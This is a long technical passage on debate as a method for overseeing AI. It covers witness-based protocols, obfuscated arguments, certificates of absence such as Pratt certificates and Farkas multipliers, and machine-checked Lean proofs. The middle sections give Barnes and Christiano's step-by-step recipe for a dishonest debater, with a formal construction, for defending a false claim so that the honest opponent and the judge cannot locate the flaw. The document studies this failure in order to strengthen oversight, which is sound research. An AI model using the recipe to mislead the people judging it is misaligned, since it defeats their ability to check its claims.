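Both theorems assume that Alice already has the witness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from the fact that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and they count only the computation needed for checking. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* gives the example of a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns, in which Alice claims that some row is all zeros. With m = 64, checking a row takes 64 look-ups, but each row has only one chance in 2^64 of being all zeros. About 63% of such tables contain at least one all-zero row, so a debater who hasn't happened to find one doesn't know which side is right. Anyone who plans a debate therefore has to allow separately for the computation needed to search. The protocol works well when a testing tool or a user's bug report has already supplied an input that serves as the witness.

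Alice loses if she is right but has no witness. She has to name something at step 1, Bob finds the error in her transcript, and the judge records that no witness exists. If she has other evidence, such as a log of last night's failure, the parties can agree in advance that the check will accept it together with an argument that it is genuine. If she has nothing that the check accepts, the result depends on the default verdict, which a later section discusses. In training, such losses teach the model to answer "no" whenever a witness is hard to find.

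Alice can also lose with a good witness if her predictions of human judgement are slightly off. If she is right about 99% of the 2,000 questions, about 20 lines of her transcript are wrong, and a dishonest Bob needs to find only one of them to win. An honest Bob with the same accuracy would wrongly disagree with about 20 lines, and might challenge one of those instead of Alice's real error. The theorems avoid this problem by letting both debaters consult the human-judgement oracle directly. Chen and colleagues suggest making the check more tolerant, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

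Alice also has to reveal the witness to Bob and the judge, which she may not want to do if it is an input that lets an attacker into a system. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proves that debates with an efficient honest opponent cannot in general keep the witness from the opponent and the judge. The paper avoids this problem by having people attach a digital signature to each answer. Alice can then prove that she has a witness without showing it or needing an opponent. But she has to collect a real signed answer to every question she uses. In the code example, that means up to 2,000 answers from people, while a debate needs at most one.

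The last limit is the length of the transcript. Alice has to write all of it and Bob has to recompute it, so the protocol doesn't help in the earlier example, where a shortcut takes 10,000 steps but its human-checkable version takes a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that doubly-efficient debate avoids the need for unlimited debaters "at the price of solving a more limited class of problems". Li and colleagues add that it left in doubt whether debate could be used to break down very complex problems, as originally hoped.

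*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* examines an obvious remedy, in which Alice writes only the 10,000 lines of the shortcut and expands whichever one Bob disputes into steps that people can judge. If each line expands into 100 million steps, the work falls from a trillion steps to about 100 million. But Bob could find the error in the earlier protocol only because he could recompute every line. Some lines of the shortcut may be claims that neither debater can check within its budget, so Bob may know that one of them is false without knowing which.

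## Why a claim that nothing exists can defeat an honest opponent

A claim that nothing exists is easy to divide into smaller claims that neither debater can check. "No input crashes the function" follows from 256 smaller claims, one for each value of the first byte, and each of these follows from 256 more. If some input does crash the function, at least one of the smaller claims is false. But an honest debater who knows about the crash from a log, and doesn't know which input caused it, can't say which one is false.

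### A four-digit example

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether 8051 is prime. Alice, who is honest, says it is composite, meaning it has a factor other than 1 and itself. Bob says it has no such factor.

Alice can be sure that she is right without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^8050 by 8051 leaves 2274, so 8051 is not prime. The calculation takes twelve squarings and eight doublings if Alice keeps only the remainder at each step, and it does not reveal the factors. Bob can do the same calculation, so both debaters know that his answer is false.

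Bob argues for it anyway. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 8051 is a little under 90. He therefore claims that 8051 has no factor from 2 to 89, and supports this with four subclaims:

1. It has no factor from 2 to 23.
2. It has no factor from 24 to 45.
3. It has no factor from 46 to 67.
4. It has no factor from 68 to 89.

If all four claims were true, 8051 would be prime, so Alice can't fault the logic. She has to attack one of the ranges, and the debate then continues on that range only. If she picks a range below 68, Bob's claim about it is true and he wins. If she picks 68 to 89, he splits it into 68 to 78 and 79 to 89, and she has to guess again. The factor she needs is 83 (8051 = 83 × 97), and she has a 1 in 88 chance of reaching it by guessing.

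With only 88 numbers to try, Alice would do the divisions, so Bob's method works only with a number too large for that.

### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has published, to illustrate the problem. The honest debater runs a primality test, which finds that the number is composite, and proves that the test is never wrong when it gives this result. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and, separately, that it has none above X. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be wrong.

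If Alice could reliably say on which side of X the error lies, she could factor RSA-2048 by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges, finding a factor after about a thousand answers. Her own proof is correct, so she knows that at least one of Bob's two claims is wrong, but she can't reliably say which.

Bob can reply in the same words that Alice's proof must have a bad step somewhere, although he can't say where. If the debate expands either argument fully, it ends at some small claim that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That claim is always true in Alice's argument, and in Bob's it is true unless the debate lands on a factor, which is very rare.

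Barnes and Christiano do not believe that this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The two arguments look very different, and Alice may be able to persuade the judge that checking a primality proof is much easier than factoring. If so, the fact that nobody has found a mistake in her proof is good evidence that it has none, but the same fact about Bob's argument is not. Her calculation is also only about 2,000 squarings long, so she could write out every line and let Bob challenge one, as in a debate with a witness. She loses only if the rules require the debate to examine Bob's argument instead of hers.

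The example also depends on what the debaters can factor, which has been changing. On September 19, 2026, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Each factor has 135 digits, and anyone can check them with one multiplication, so a debater who claimed today that RSA-896 has no factors would lose at once. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, counts this as the second factoring record in 16 days but considers RSA-2048 beyond the reach of classical computers. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November AI agents at Google DeepMind found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

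The announcement of December 5 is harder to interpret. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm. The companies say the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected, but those standards don't rely on factoring. The most direct public evidence about factoring is a Financial Times report that the research did not break RSA-2048. The report cites two people familiar with the matter and is relayed in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). As far as the public record shows, Alice still can't factor RSA-2048.

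### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano call arguments like Bob's obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A few bad steps make the argument invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is so long that nobody is likely to find one by searching. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

But a critic can also say that a good argument has a mistake somewhere without being able to point to it. Suppose Bob's argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and in another debate Alice defends a true conclusion with 1,000 true steps, all of which have to hold. The critic says the same thing in both debates. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find no mistake in Alice's argument, and will miss the one in Bob's 98% of the time.

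Another condition is that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that a competent critic would have found a flaw if there were one. This claim may be false, or the debater may not know whether it is true. Or the debater may know it from having seen many similar arguments, but be unable to turn that experience into steps the judge can follow.

Bob needs little computation for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on obfuscation that a dishonest debater can divide an easy problem into intractable ones. Checking whether 8051 is prime takes twenty small operations, but Bob's subclaims turn it into a search for a factor, and he doesn't have to do that search.

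### The physics debates

Researchers had raised this possibility several years before anyone saw it in practice. It appeared in Barnes and Christiano's experiments, in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The judges had to know less than the debaters, so they were screened by having to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. An earlier group of crowd workers, hired without this screening, had judged poorly. A separate person, who did not see the debate, answered questions about what the problem's wording meant.

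In each round, a debater broke the question into subquestions and answered them, and the opponent could propose different answers. The debate then moved into one of the subquestions, and this repeated until the judge could decide. Debaters gave probabilities with their answers. At first the debater with the better answer won, which rewarded overconfidence. If a claim was 98% likely to be true, a debater who said 99.99% would beat one who said 98% in 98 debates out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced this with a scoring rule that gives an honest probability the best score on average.

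They also let each answer depend on the answers before it. In the 8051 example, Alice could say that "no factor from 2 to 23" is 75% likely. Given that, she would put 67% on no factor from 24 to 45, then 50% on none from 46 to 67, and 0% on none from 68 to 89, because at least one range must contain a factor. Her probabilities are now consistent, but they only spread her doubt evenly over the four ranges, and they would be the same if the factor were 11. A reader of the experiment report noticed the same thing in one of the physics debates, where the honest debater gave the probabilities that anyone would give knowing only that the conclusion was false.

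As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They published three examples as trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node of a tree holds a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to its subquestions are supposed to imply its own dishonest answer. Somewhere in the tree, a step doesn't follow or an answer is plainly wrong. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw short of examining every node, and at the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained it.

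For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew trees for some honest arguments, which did not look much more promising. Two of these trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument filled in. At the ends of the branches, the widest gap between the two debaters' probabilities was about 100% against 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim before siding with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to ask of a judge.

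The evidence is qualitative, and the report includes no win rates. When the same reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The tactic also appeared in debates without a fixed structure, but it mattered less there because dishonest debaters had easier tricks, such as ambiguity and changing the subject.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

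Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that works for any answer, true or false:

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it has enough content that, if it is false and you may assume it, it helps to support your answer.
3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
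5. Repeat.

Because the subclaim has a 50% chance of being true, Alice has no reason to attack it rather than the implication. She would attack the subclaim if it were almost certainly false, and if it were almost certainly true, she would know that the implication was at fault and attack that instead. As the argument goes on, Bob either ends up defending something true or accumulates false claims that he may take for granted, and with enough of those he can defend almost anything.

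Bob can use an exact version of this in formal logic. Let F be the false claim that Bob wants to defend, and write X ⇒ Y for "if X, then Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false. Bob picks a statement A that neither debater can evaluate, such as "the second-to-last binary digit of the smaller factor of RSA-2048 is 1", and makes two claims: A, and A ⇒ F. Together they imply F. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of Bob's two claims is false, and Alice has to know whether A is true to attack the right one.

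Bob then splits both claims again with two more unknown statements, B and C. He supports A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. He supports A ⇒ F with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). The facts decide which of these four claims is false:

| The facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

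Each further round doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After twenty rounds there are 1,048,576 claims. To find the false one, Alice has to judge twenty unknown statements correctly in a row. If she can only guess, her chance is about one in a million. If she could judge each statement with 90% accuracy, she would find the false claim 12% of the time.

F can be any false claim, so Bob could in principle use this to defend "some input crashes the function" as well. The rules for a debate with a witness stop him by making him name the input, so Alice can run the check herself and find the first bad line. A claim that nothing exists has no object to name, so it doesn't commit Bob to a computation that Alice can repeat.

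### Can the honest debater expose the trick?

Alice could instead argue that Bob's argument is the suspicious kind. A reader who suggested this was told that it is the natural next step, but that Alice's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has worked through many problems may feel that a certain approach will get messy, and debate is bad at conveying that kind of knowledge.

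Obfuscated arguments also don't seem to have any visible feature that reliably distinguishes them from honest ones. They don't follow the route by which the debater reached its belief, but honest arguments often don't either. Like many honest arguments, they are long and need every part to hold. People have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

Another suggestion was that each debater write out its whole argument in advance, so that the opponent can quote from it and point to a contradiction or an unsupported line. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this is close to how they would run a debate in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write down and search in full. Barnes and Christiano point out that debate is hardly needed for those arguments, since a model trained to imitate a human checker could go over every line.

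They conclude that people can trust a long argument only when a random search through it would find a flaw if there was one. This holds if the argument is small compared with the computation available, or if it is robust, meaning that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. A claim that no witness exists among 2^64 inputs meets neither condition, because there are too many inputs to search and a single witness refutes it.

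### Why unlimited debaters and short debates hide the problem

This problem does not arise if the debaters have unlimited computing power, because Alice could factor RSA-2048, evaluate A, B and C, and always attack the false claim. The PSPACE theorem assumes such debaters, as does its later extension to NEXP, a larger class that includes questions with exponentially long proofs. The hope was that real systems, though limited, would have learned clever ways to represent a problem and could explain just the disputed part to the judge. Barnes and Christiano came to see this hope as overly optimistic.

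The problem doesn't show up in the judge's workload either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict when both debaters play perfectly. They prove that if a polynomial-time judge can settle a question through a debate of polynomial length, a judge who reads only about log n bits can settle it too, where n is the length of the input. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log n bits.

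Suppose the input is a table with one bit for each of the 2^64 inputs to the function, recording whether it causes a crash. The debater who says that a crash exists gives a 64-bit address, and the judge reads the address and the bit stored there, 65 bits in all. The number is the same whether the original claim was "some input crashes it" or "no input crashes it", because the judge only has to swap the verdicts. By this measure the two claims are equally easy to judge, but the measure leaves out the work of finding the address, which may take the debater 2^64 tests.

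### Why one strong prover is not enough

In theory, a single powerful system could use the sum-check protocol described earlier to prove coNP claims that nothing exists, with no opponent. But the protocol needs both a very strong prover and a formula that the verifier can inspect.

The protocol turns a formula such as "(x or y) and not x" into arithmetic, as (x + y − xy)(1 − x), where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. At the end, the verifier replaces the variables with random numbers, for instance x = 3 and y = 5, and works out the value itself, which is 14. If a person's judgement H(x, y) replaces the formula, the person can say whether a particular order counts as empty, but they have no judgement of an order for which x = 3 and y = 5, because x and y are yes-or-no facts. One can define a polynomial that agrees with H on the four real cases, but its value at (3, 5) is 8H(0,0) − 12H(1,0)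 − 10H(0,1) + 15H(1,1), which depends on all four judgements. With 64 variables it would depend on 2^64 of them.

No protocol avoids this problem. Suppose a black box holds N answers and a prover claims that all of them are "no". The verifier can question the prover for as long as it likes but can look up at most q of the answers. If the claim is true, the verifier must accept with probability at least 2/3. Now suppose one answer, picked at random, is changed to "yes", and a dishonest prover behaves exactly as the honest one did. The verifier notices a difference only if it looks up the changed answer, which happens with probability at most q/N, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − q/N. Soundness requires that probability to be at most 1/3, so q must be at least N/3. For eight-byte inputs, that is about 6 × 10^18 look-ups.

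Fortnow and Sipser showed in 1988 that there is a black box relative to which some coNP questions have no interactive proof, and Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that the same is true of almost every random black box. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes a paper by Bouland and colleagues that constructs a black box relative to which one prover can't even prove every answer that a quantum computer finds in polynomial time. Together with other recent work, the paper also gives the first black box relative to which several provers can prove more than one can.

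A debate gets past the N/3 barrier if the honest opponent knows where the "yes" is, because it can name the position and the judge can look up that one answer. An opponent that has searched only part of the box may not have found the "yes", and then the judge is no better off than with a single prover.

### What a search costs in December 2026

How often this happens depends on how much computation it takes to search for a witness, and the theoretical answer has just changed for the well-known problem 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a formula made of clauses with three variables (or their negations) each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm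 for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

Both companies' algorithms count the satisfying assignments, so they settle a claim that none exists in the same time as a claim that one does. The debater still has to convince the judge that the count is right.

The gain is so far only theoretical. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's bound is n multiplied by log log n / √(log n), up to a constant. With logarithms to base 2, the multiplier is 1 for 65,536 variables and still 0.75 for 2^64. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer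 could store. Fortnow predicts, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical solvers already use.

The result also doesn't carry over to NP in general. For the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through n cities), the best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A debater who failed to find a witness could once cite the hypothesis to argue that nobody should expect it to succeed. That argument no longer works for 3-SAT, and the main theoretical reason for thinking many other problems hard is gone too, although, as Fortnow notes, they may still be hard.

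All these algorithms exploit an explicit formula. With a black box, an algorithm can only look up the function's answers. To be certain that none of N answers is "yes", an ordinary computer has to look up all N, since any answer it skips could be a "yes". A debater who can read the function's source code is usually better off, but nobody can read the code for human judgement.

For pure machine tests, whether a debater can find the one crashing input depends on the size of N. Ten million processors that each run a million tests a second could try all eight-byte inputs in about three weeks, so a debater with that much hardware could find the crashing input and win. For sixteen-byte inputs, the same machines would need about 10^18 years.

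## Replacing a claim of absence with a certificate

A debater who claims that nothing of some kind exists can sometimes show the judge a certificate of absence, an object that could not exist if the claim were false. The debaters then argue about that object. This is the strongest way to recast a universal claim, because it does not weaken the claim.

### Prime numbers

When Bob argued that 8051 was prime, he split its possible factors into ranges that, for a large enough number, neither debater could search. The number 8053 really is prime, and Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, gives an honest debater something better to show. The certificate for 8053 consists of the number 2 and the factorisation 8052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. To check it, the judge's computer multiplies out the factorisation, raises 2 to five powers and divides each result by 8053:

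| Power of 2 | Remainder modulo 8053 |
|---|---|
| 8052 | 1 |
| 8052/2 = 4026 | 8052 |
| 8052/3 = 2684 | 3497 |
| 8052/11 = 732 | 2180 |
| 8052/61 = 132 | 6694 |

The first remainder has to be 1, and none of the others may be 1.

The proof that this rules out every factor uses the sequence that starts at 1 and doubles at each step, keeping only the remainder modulo 8053. The sequence first returns to 1 after some number of doublings, k, and then repeats, so it is at 1 only after k, 2k, 3k doublings and so on. It is at 1 after 8052 doublings, so k divides 8052. If k were smaller than 8052, it would also divide 4026, 2684, 732 or 132, and one of the last four remainders would be 1, but none is. So k is 8052, and the sequence takes 8052 different values before it repeats. It can never be 0, so it takes every value from 1 to 8052. If one of those values other than 1 were a factor of 8053, every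 later value would be a multiple of that factor and the sequence could never return to 1, so 8053 has no such factor.

The argument works only if 2, 3, 11 and 61 are prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 85 is prime, using the base 4 and factoring 84 as 6 × 14, as if 6 and 14 were prime. Dividing 4^84 by 85 leaves remainder 1, and dividing 4^14 or 4^6 by 85 leaves 16, so the check passes even though 85 = 5 × 17. Here k is 4, which divides 84 but neither 14 nor 6. With the real prime factors of 84, the check would have failed at 4^28, which leaves 1. A Pratt certificate therefore includes a certificate for each prime factor used, then for each prime factor used in those certificates, and so on down to 2. The full certificate for 8053 also covers 61, 11, 5 and 3, and checking it requires computing sixteen powers.

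Pratt proves that every prime p has a certificate of at most 4 log₂ p lines. For a 617-digit prime, the limit is about 8,200 lines, and checking them takes at most about 25 million multiplications. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) gives a computer-checked proof that any number with such a certificate is prime.

Finding the certificate can be much harder than checking it, because the debater has to factor p − 1. Fast tests can show that a 617-digit number is prime without factoring anything, so a debater with only Pratt's method could know the number is prime but have no certificate. Newer certificates based on elliptic curves avoid this problem. A transcript of the polynomial-time primality test found in 2002 would also serve as a certificate.

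### Inequalities with no solution

Suppose a workshop has 12 hours of carpentry and 9 hours of painting available. A table takes 3 hours of carpentry and 1 of painting, and a chair takes 1 hour of carpentry and 2 of painting. A customer wants at least seven pieces of furniture. If x is the number of tables and y the number of chairs, the workshop needs

- 3x + y ≤ 12
- x + 2y ≤ 9
- x + y ≥ 7

A debater who says that no production plan works can prove it by giving three multipliers, 1, 2 and 5, one for each inequality. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 5x + 5y ≤ 30. Five times the third gives 5x + 5y ≥ 35. No x and y can satisfy both, so the three inequalities have no solution, even in fractions. The judge has to check a few multiplications and additions, and an opponent who objects has to say which one is wrong.

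Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution. In matrix form, either some x satisfies Ax ≤ b, or some vector of nonnegative multipliers u satisfies uᵀA = 0 and uᵀb < 0, but not both. In the example, with the third inequality rewritten as −x − y ≤ −7, uᵀb is 12 + 18 − 35 = −5.

A debater can find the multipliers by eliminating one variable at a time. Adding three times the third inequality to the first removes x and leaves −2y ≤ −9. Adding the third to the second also removes x and leaves y ≤ 2. Adding twice this result to −2y ≤ −9 gives 0 ≤ −5, so the multipliers for the three inequalities are 1, 2 and 5. If elimination never reaches a contradiction, the debater can work back through the steps to a solution, which is why the lemma holds. Elimination gets slow for large systems, but polynomial-time methods exist, so a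 bounded debater can find the certificate as well as check it.

This stops working if x and y must be whole numbers. The equation 2x + 2y = 5 has no whole-number solution, but it has fractional ones, so no multipliers can produce a contradiction. A debater could point out that the left side is even, but nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every such system.

### Colourings and formulas

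Colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c, with a and b different, has all three numbers in one colour. For the numbers up to 8 this is possible (make 1, 2, 4 and 8 blue and the rest red). For the numbers up to 9 it is impossible. A debater could list all 512 colourings, but three cases are enough. The two colours are interchangeable, so we can assume that 1 is blue:

| Case | Colours that follow | Contradiction |
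|---|---|---|
| 4 is blue | 3 and 5 are red, so 2 and 8 are blue, so 6 and 9 are red | 3 + 6 = 9 is all red |
| 4 and 3 are red | 7 is blue, so 6 and 8 are red, so 2 is blue, so 5 is red | 3 + 5 = 8 is all red |
| 4 is red, 3 is blue | 2 is red, so 6 is blue, so 5 and 7 are red | 2 + 5 = 7 is all red |

An opponent can object that the cases are incomplete or that one colour does not follow, and the judge can check either objection in seconds.

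The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has the same form, with a² + b² = c² in place of a + b = c. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, 2016) found a suitable colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7824 and proved that none exists for 1 to 7825. The number of colourings to rule out has 2,356 digits (*Introduction for the general public*, a web page about the result).

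Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a logical formula and split it into a million cases, each of which fixes the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers. A program called a SAT solver, which looks for assignments that satisfy a formula, then wrote a step-by-step refutation of each case. A further proof shows that the cases cover every possibility. The two answers differ enormously in size:

| Object | Size or cost |
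|---|---|
| The colouring for 7824 | Under a kilobyte, checkable in a second |
| The full proof for 7825 | Almost 200 terabytes |
| The same proof, compressed | 14 terabytes |
| The list of cases, from which anyone can regenerate the proof | 68 gigabytes |
| Regenerating the proof | About 13,000 CPU hours |
| Checking it | About 16,000 CPU hours |

Debate would help the judge here. If an opponent names a faulty case, the judge's computer only has to check that case, which takes about a minute on average, instead of running for 16,000 hours. The opponent still has to do the long check to find the faulty case.

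Nobody appears to have published a much smaller proof since. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check with a formally verified program. The regenerated proof took up 175 terabytes, or 389 terabytes in the more detailed format this program needed.

Proofs of other claims of absence vary widely in size. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) describes a two-petabyte proof that the numbers from 1 to 161 can't be divided into five parts without some a, b and a + b ending up in the same part. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019), which concerns tilings of space by cubes, includes a 224-gigabyte computer proof, but the checker needed only about a tenth of its steps. In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), the researchers checked each part of their proof, deleted it and published only a hash, a short fingerprint of the file.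 This saves storage, but anyone who doubts the result has to regenerate the proof.

### Programs

For programs, the usual certificate is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before a loop starts and still holds after each pass through it. Suppose the eight-byte function from the code change adds up its eight bytes, divides the total by 8, drops any remainder and looks up that position in a table with positions 0 to 255. It crashes if the position is beyond the end of the table. The debater who says that no input crashes it offers this invariant: after i bytes, the total is between 0 and 255 × i. There are three things to check:

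1. Before the loop, i and the total are both 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If it holds after i bytes, the next byte adds at most 255, so it holds after i + 1 bytes.
3. After eight bytes the total is at most 2,040, and 2,040 divided by 8 is 255, the last position in the table.

These three checks cover all 2^64 inputs. If the table stopped at position 254, the third check would fail, and an input of eight bytes all equal to 255 would crash the function. A check can also fail on a safe program if the debater picked an invariant too weak to prove it safe.

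Invariants can also show that a program never returns a wrong value. Pratt uses one for the method that computes the powers in his certificates. To find x^b, a program starts with u = x, v = b and w = 1. When v is even, it squares u and halves v. When v is odd, it multiplies w by u and subtracts 1 from v. Neither step changes w × u^v, which equals x^b at the start. When v reaches 0, u^v is 1, so w is x^b. For 2^8052 the program takes 21 steps.

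The hard part is finding the invariant. No algorithm can do it for every program, because such an algorithm could decide whether any given program ever crashes, and Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

### Running the debate on the certificate

The debate runs as it does with a witness, except that Alice now claims absence and presents a certificate in place of one. Before the debate, the parties also have to make sure that no certificate can pass the check if the claim of absence is false. For primes and inequalities, a theorem guarantees this. Bob can attack one line of Alice's transcript as before. If he has a counterexample, such as a crashing input, he can show that instead and win immediately.

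Requiring a certificate prevents the obfuscated arguments of the previous section, because Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that Bob can recompute. If Bob has an input that crashes the function, he can also find the error in a false invariant proof by running the function on that input until the invariant first fails.

If Bob wins by pointing out a faulty line in the certificate, the judge learns only that this certificate is bad. The code may still be free of crashes, so the parties need a rule for what happens next, which a later section discusses.

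### Questions with checkable proofs of both answers

In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define Γ(T) as the class of questions whose answer, whether "yes" or "no", always has a proof that a machine can check in at most T steps. The machine may consult the human-judgement oracle. When T is polynomial in the length of the question, Γ(T) is the intersection of NP and coNP, both with access to that oracle.

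Primality is in Γ, because a factor proves that a number is composite and a Pratt certificate proves that it is prime. Pratt noted that his result made primality the first question known to be in both NP and coNP without a known polynomial-time algorithm. He knew of only one other, whether a proposed solution to a linear optimisation problem is the best possible. Researchers later found polynomial-time algorithms for both.

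No fast classical algorithm for factoring is publicly known. "Does m have a factor between 2 and n?" is still in Γ, because the full list of m's prime factors, with a Pratt certificate for each, proves either answer. For example, 8051 = 83 × 97, and both factors are prime, so 8051 has no factor from 2 to 82. The same kind of list would settle every such question about RSA-2048, but a debater who doesn't know the factors can't write it.

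A bounded debater may be unable to find the certificate, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a condition they call provability. They split the check of a proof into halves, then quarters, and so on down to single steps, and require that one available model can answer every question that comes up.

### Machine-checked proofs by AI systems

AI systems have become much better at writing certificates for mathematical questions. Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A small program called the kernel checks each proof, and other programs can check it independently (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). A Lean proof that no object has some property is a certificate of absence, whatever the subject.

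Fermat's Last Theorem is a claim of this sort: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of it, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post's author ran out of memory trying to check the proof, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The startup Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that no finite simple groups (the building blocks of finite symmetry) exist outside a known list.

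Some of these proofs are cheap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that OpenAI announced the solutions in August, each with a Lean proof, at a total computing cost of about $2,000. They include lower bounds for a function called the permanent, which are proofs that no circuit below a certain size can compute it. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's system has in some cases produced a complete checked proof for an open problem in about 24 hours. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers in Lean.

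### A proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the debaters were arguing about. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. The opposite mistake, adding a condition that no numbers meet, is more dangerous because it makes the theorem trivially true, and Lean will accept a short proof of it.

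Of the 290 OpenAI results from October that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, proves a corollary. Even reading a statement can take a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

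SAT solvers raise the same problem. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) points out that no formal method can guarantee that a formula captures the original conjecture. Heule and colleagues kept the risk of a mismatch small by generating their formula with a 19-line program, short enough for a person to check.

In a debate, the opponent should therefore be allowed to attack the statement as well as the proof. It can do this by giving a witness, an example that the formal statement treats differently from the question the judge asked. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the witness is a = b = c = 0. For the code change, it could be a crash that the formal model leaves out, such as a division by zero when the statement covers only reads outside memory.

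### When no usable certificate exists

Pratt notes that NP equals coNP exactly when some NP-complete question is also in coNP. So if the two classes differ, no kind of certificate is short for every network without a long route, or for every formula that no assignment satisfies. Individual cases may still be easy, such as the machine with only one link.

The 7825 result has a 200-terabyte proof and a much shorter explanation, but the explanation depends on a claim that is just as hard to check. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7824, 5180 and 5865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7800 both have the other colour. Since 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², giving 7825 either colour would complete a Pythagorean triple of that colour. The claim about every valid colouring covers an astronomical number of cases, and Heule and colleagues established it by computer. A debater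 who offers the short explanation therefore replaces one claim of absence with another. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

Other certificates exist but take too much computation to produce. Heule and colleagues estimated that their solver would need about 300,000 CPU hours with its standard settings, and they reduced this to 35,000 by tuning the rule that splits the problem into cases. A debater limited to 100,000 CPU hours could have proved the claim with the tuned rule but not with the standard one.

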